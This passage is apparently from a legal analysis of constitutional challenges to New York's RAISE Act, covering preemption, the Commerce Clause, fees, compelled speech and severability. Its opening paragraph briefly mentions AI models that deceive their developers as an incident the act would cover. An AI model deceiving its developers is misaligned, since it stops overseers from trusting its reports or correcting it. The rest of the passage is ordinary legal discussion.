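No known federal rule qualifies yet, and DIGIT isn't known to have designated one. A 2022 federal statute calls for major cyberattacks to be reported within 72 hours, but it covers critical infrastructure and wasn't written for AI models that deceive their developers. The White House's review of new models is even less suitable, because companies can't read its standard and so can't follow it. In September 2026 an ethics watchdog sued for information about what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues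 To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

Under this option, the designated document can be guidance from a federal agency that federal law doesn't require anyone to follow. But once a developer elects to follow it, failing to comply violates New York law.

This clause would help New York in court by showing that the state doesn't insist on duplicate reporting. But it covers only incident reports, so a developer would still have to register, pay the fee, publish its framework and send DIGIT its summaries of internal risks. The clause also couldn't protect the act from a federal statute that expressly forbade state reporting rules.

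### Does the act burden interstate commerce too much?

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have long inferred from this power a limit on state laws, called the dormant Commerce Clause, which applies even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. A state law that discriminates against out-of-state business is nearly always invalid. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is invalid only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

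Opponents of state AI laws rely heavily on this limit. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, argues that some proposals impose out-of-state costs that substantially outweigh their in-state benefits, and leave developers few ways to reduce those costs. *The Obstruction Doctrine* (Frazier, 2026), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues more broadly that states may not obstruct the conditions a national market requires.

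*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes both arguments harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Nearly all the affected farms were in other states, and producers said they would have to change how they raised pigs nationwide. The Supreme Court ruled that those effects weren't enough to invalidate the law. The justices disagreed about how to weigh costs against benefits, but six preserved the *Pike* test, so a developer could still try to prove an excessive burden.

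New York's law imposes a lighter burden than California's pork law did, because a developer mainly has to write and publish documents, while a pork producer had to rebuild barns. The legislature noted in its findings that many large developers already published safety frameworks before the law required them to. A company can also use much of the same framework in California and Illinois, which reduces the added cost of New York's law. A judge would have to weigh that cost against the benefit of preventing an incident that kills more than 50 people.

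The act's reach gives the companies a better argument. Once a model is available in New York, its developer has to report on internal uses in Texas and on incidents anywhere in the world. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that companies can now adapt their services state by state, which weakens the old claim that one state's internet law controls the whole country. That is true of a website's age check but less true here, because a company can't train a separate model for New Yorkers. Even so, the act only requires the company to describe its training and safeguards, not to change them.

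The Second Circuit has also read the doctrine narrowly. In July 2025 it upheld a New York law that requires gun companies to take steps against the misuse of their products. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center, which filed a brief supporting the state, the court emphasized that the doctrine is mainly aimed at economic protectionism. The RAISE Act doesn't protect local AI companies from outside competitors, since it imposes the same duties on an AI laboratory in Brooklyn as on one in San Francisco.

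American Innovators Network's *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech* sets out the doctrine on behalf of smaller technology companies. Those companies would struggle to use the doctrine against this act, because the act's most expensive duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

### The exemption for New York universities

One provision does treat the two sides of the state line differently, because the exemption for academic research covers only colleges in New York.

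Nonprofits can bring discrimination claims too. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Town of Harrison* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a Maine tax exemption that favored charities serving mainly local residents. The Second Circuit applied the doctrine strictly in *Variscite NY Four, LLC v. New York State Cannabis Control Board* (2025), a case about a licensing system that gave better odds to applicants with marijuana convictions in New York. In March 2026, a federal judge let another challenge to the state's cannabis licenses proceed (Reisman, *Judge Lets NY Cannabis Licensing Challenge Proceed*, 2026).

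New York could reply that it supervises its own colleges in other ways, but it would struggle to explain why research in Boston is more dangerous than research in Buffalo. The exemption for Empire AI is easier to defend, because courts give states more freedom to favor public projects than private ones. A commercial developer would gain little from challenging either exemption, because a court could end the exemption and leave the developer's duties in place.

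### Are the fees fair to out-of-state companies?

Companies might also challenge the fee. In *American Trucking Associations v. Scheiner* (1987), the Supreme Court struck down Pennsylvania's flat charges on trucks because trucks from other states paid far more per mile driven there. An AI company that earns 2% of its revenue in New York could make a similar argument if DFS charged it as much as a company that earns 20% there.

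One way to test such a charge is to imagine that every state adopted it. If each of eight developers paid an equal $1.3 million share of DIGIT's budget, and all 50 states had identical offices, each company would owe:

50 × $1.3 million = $65 million a year

That is about 11% of revenue for a company with $600 million in sales, but 0.2% for one with $30 billion. New York could answer that each state would be recovering the cost of its own work, and that a local company would pay as much as an out-of-state one. The state has a good chance of winning. DFS could improve that chance by dividing the cost according to each company's revenue in New York, which the words "pro rata" allow.

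### When can a state make a company speak?

The First Amendment limits laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. Companies have less protection when they are dealing with customers. Judges use three main tests:

- **Deferential review**, from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A state may require purely factual and uncontroversial information about a company's own goods or services. The requirement must reasonably relate to a state interest and not be unduly burdensome.
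- **Intermediate scrutiny**, for other rules on commercial speech. The state must show a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the law.
- **Strict scrutiny**, for most rules on the content of other speech. The state needs a compelling reason and a narrowly written law, and it usually loses.

An article on the legal site Mondaq predicted in December 2025 that the federal government might challenge the RAISE Act's frameworks as compelled speech, arguing that they force developers to adopt "ideological" safety standards. That argument doesn't fit the final act very well, because each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. It is harder to determine which legal test applies to each document.

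The most important recent ruling is the Second Circuit's *DoorDash, Inc. v. City of New York* (2026). New York City had ordered delivery apps to give restaurants their customers' names, phone numbers and addresses. On August 5, the court refused to apply deferential review because this information was about the customers, not the apps' own service. The city then lost under intermediate scrutiny because it had presumed that customers agreed to share their data and made them opt out again with every order, without showing why a simple opt-in wouldn't work.

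The government lost the case, but the court's reasoning helps DIGIT. A framework describes how a company handles the risks of its own models, much as a calorie count describes a restaurant's own food. In a separate opinion, Judge Park noted that governments have long required disclosures to protect consumers' health and safety.

Later that month, Judge John Cronan rejected X's challenge to New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act, Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters. The law requires social media companies to report how they deal with hate speech, disinformation and similar content. Cronan considered the policies factual and uncontroversial information, even though their subjects are controversial. A court could give AI companies the same answer if they argued that people disagree about whether AI is dangerous.

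X had a serious counterargument. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had applied strict scrutiny to what X called an identical California law, according to MLex's *X Corp. defends legal challenge to New York content-moderation law* (2025). Engadget's *X sues New York over hate speech disclosure law* reported that California later settled and gave up the disputed provision. Ninth Circuit decisions bind federal judges in California but not judges in New York, so a company might prefer to challenge SB 53 in California first and then cite any victory when challenging New York's law.

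### Applying those rulings to the act's documents

The basic report on a new model is the safest. Its release date, languages and intended uses are plainly facts about a product.

Most of the framework should survive as well, but one requirement is vulnerable. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Says X Must Disclose Its Content Moderation Policies* explains that Cronan would have ruled differently if New York had required X to give the reasons for its policies. The RAISE Act requires a developer to publish a "justification" when it makes a material change to its framework, so a company might have to explain publicly why it now accepts a higher risk. DIGIT could reduce the legal risk by accepting a short factual account, such as new test results, instead of an argument.

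New York's courts might also save a provision by reading it narrowly. In August 2025 the Second Circuit considered another New York law, which requires social media networks to explain how they respond to reports of "hateful conduct". The court suggested the law might be invalid if networks had to address hate speech as the state defines it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Volokh v. James*. The judges asked New York's highest court what the law meant. That court decided in June 2026 that a network needn't mention the state's definition, Bloomberg Law's *New York Online Hate Speech Law Clears First Amendment Hurdle* reported. Mann and Polster (2026), in *New York Court of Appeals Roundup*, add that a network could comply by disclosing that it removes nothing.

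Under a similar reading of the RAISE Act, a company could satisfy the duty to describe its outside assessments by writing that it has none. That would make the framework easier to defend in court but less useful to DIGIT.

A court might refuse deferential review of the requirement to file confidential incident reports, because the reports go to a regulator and don't help customers choose a product. New York should still win under intermediate scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is clearly a substantial interest, and the act requires only a short statement about a few kinds of serious incident. The act's narrow definitions make it easier to defend in court, though they also weaken it as a safety measure.

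The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use are more vulnerable to a challenge. They cover models that a company may not be selling, and they must include predictions as well as facts. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that websites report how their services might harm children, partly because it forced them to give opinions. New York can point out that its act covers only assessments a company has already made. Summarizing an existing assessment is closer to reporting a fact than to forming an opinion for the government.

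The next major ruling may come in the challenge to New York's law on prices set with personal data. Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge* describes Judge Rakoff's ruling against the retailers, who have appealed. Washington Legal Foundation's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026) argues that Rakoff used the wrong test and that the state never showed any public harm. The privacy group EPIC (2026) filed a brief supporting New York. If the Second Circuit required evidence of harm, the state could cite the Hugging Face break-in and AI companies' own warnings to defend the RAISE Act.

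### Registration and the ban on misleading statements

A company could argue that registration is an illegal license to speak, because section 1428 forbids it to operate a model until it files a form and pays. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that computer code is speech, though the government may regulate what the code does. In September 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan treated rent recommendations from software as commercial speech and blocked a New York ban on landlords' use of some of them, in what the judge termed a "close call" (Devlin, 2026, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*).

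The registration requirement should survive this challenge. DIGIT has no express power to refuse a company because it dislikes a model's output, and the registration form concerns ownership and contacts. Devlin's case would be more useful against a future law that let officials restrict a model's answers or shut the model down.

The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is harder to defend in full. States can punish companies that mislead customers, but in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court held that false statements don't lose all First Amendment protection just because they are false. The act has no exception for political debate, and its good-faith defense wouldn't cover careless statements. If a chief executive carelessly understated the danger of the company's models in a newspaper article opposing new AI laws, a penalty would restrict speech about public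 policy. A court would probably uphold the ban for sales material and official reports but might block it for such an article.

| Provision | Most serious claim | Risk to New York |
|---|---|---|
| Registration before operating | License to speak | Low |
| Assessment fee | Unfair charge on interstate business | Low, but higher if every company pays the same |
| Published framework | Compelled speech | Fairly low, except for the "justification" of changes |
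| Confidential incident reports | Compelled speech | Fairly low |
| Summaries of internal risks | Compelled opinions | Moderate |
| Ban on misleading statements | Restriction of public debate | Moderate |
| Exemption for New York universities | Discrimination against other states | High, with little effect on companies |

### How much could New York lose in one ruling?

Section 4 of S8828 is a severability clause, meaning that if a court finds part of the act invalid, its ruling should apply only to that part. In its 2025 opinion on the hateful conduct law, the Second Circuit explained that New York's test is whether lawmakers would have kept the rest of a law if they had known that one part would fail. Requirements that can work independently usually survive.

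The RAISE Act's duties are mostly separate in this way. If a court struck down the requirement to give a "justification" for framework changes, companies would still have to publish the changes. If it struck down the requirement to submit summaries of internal risks, DIGIT would lose its best regular source of information on unreleased models but would keep incident reports and registration.

Losing the framework requirement would weaken the law much more, because other provisions depend on it. The Attorney General couldn't penalize a company for breaking a framework that it no longer had to write, and large developers' reports on new models would lose most of their content. Developers would still have to report incidents.

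If a court struck down the fee, every safety duty would stay in force, but DIGIT would lose the money meant to pay for its work. Lawmakers would then have to fund the office from taxes or write a fairer fee formula. The severability clause would not save these duties if a federal statute overrode all of them.
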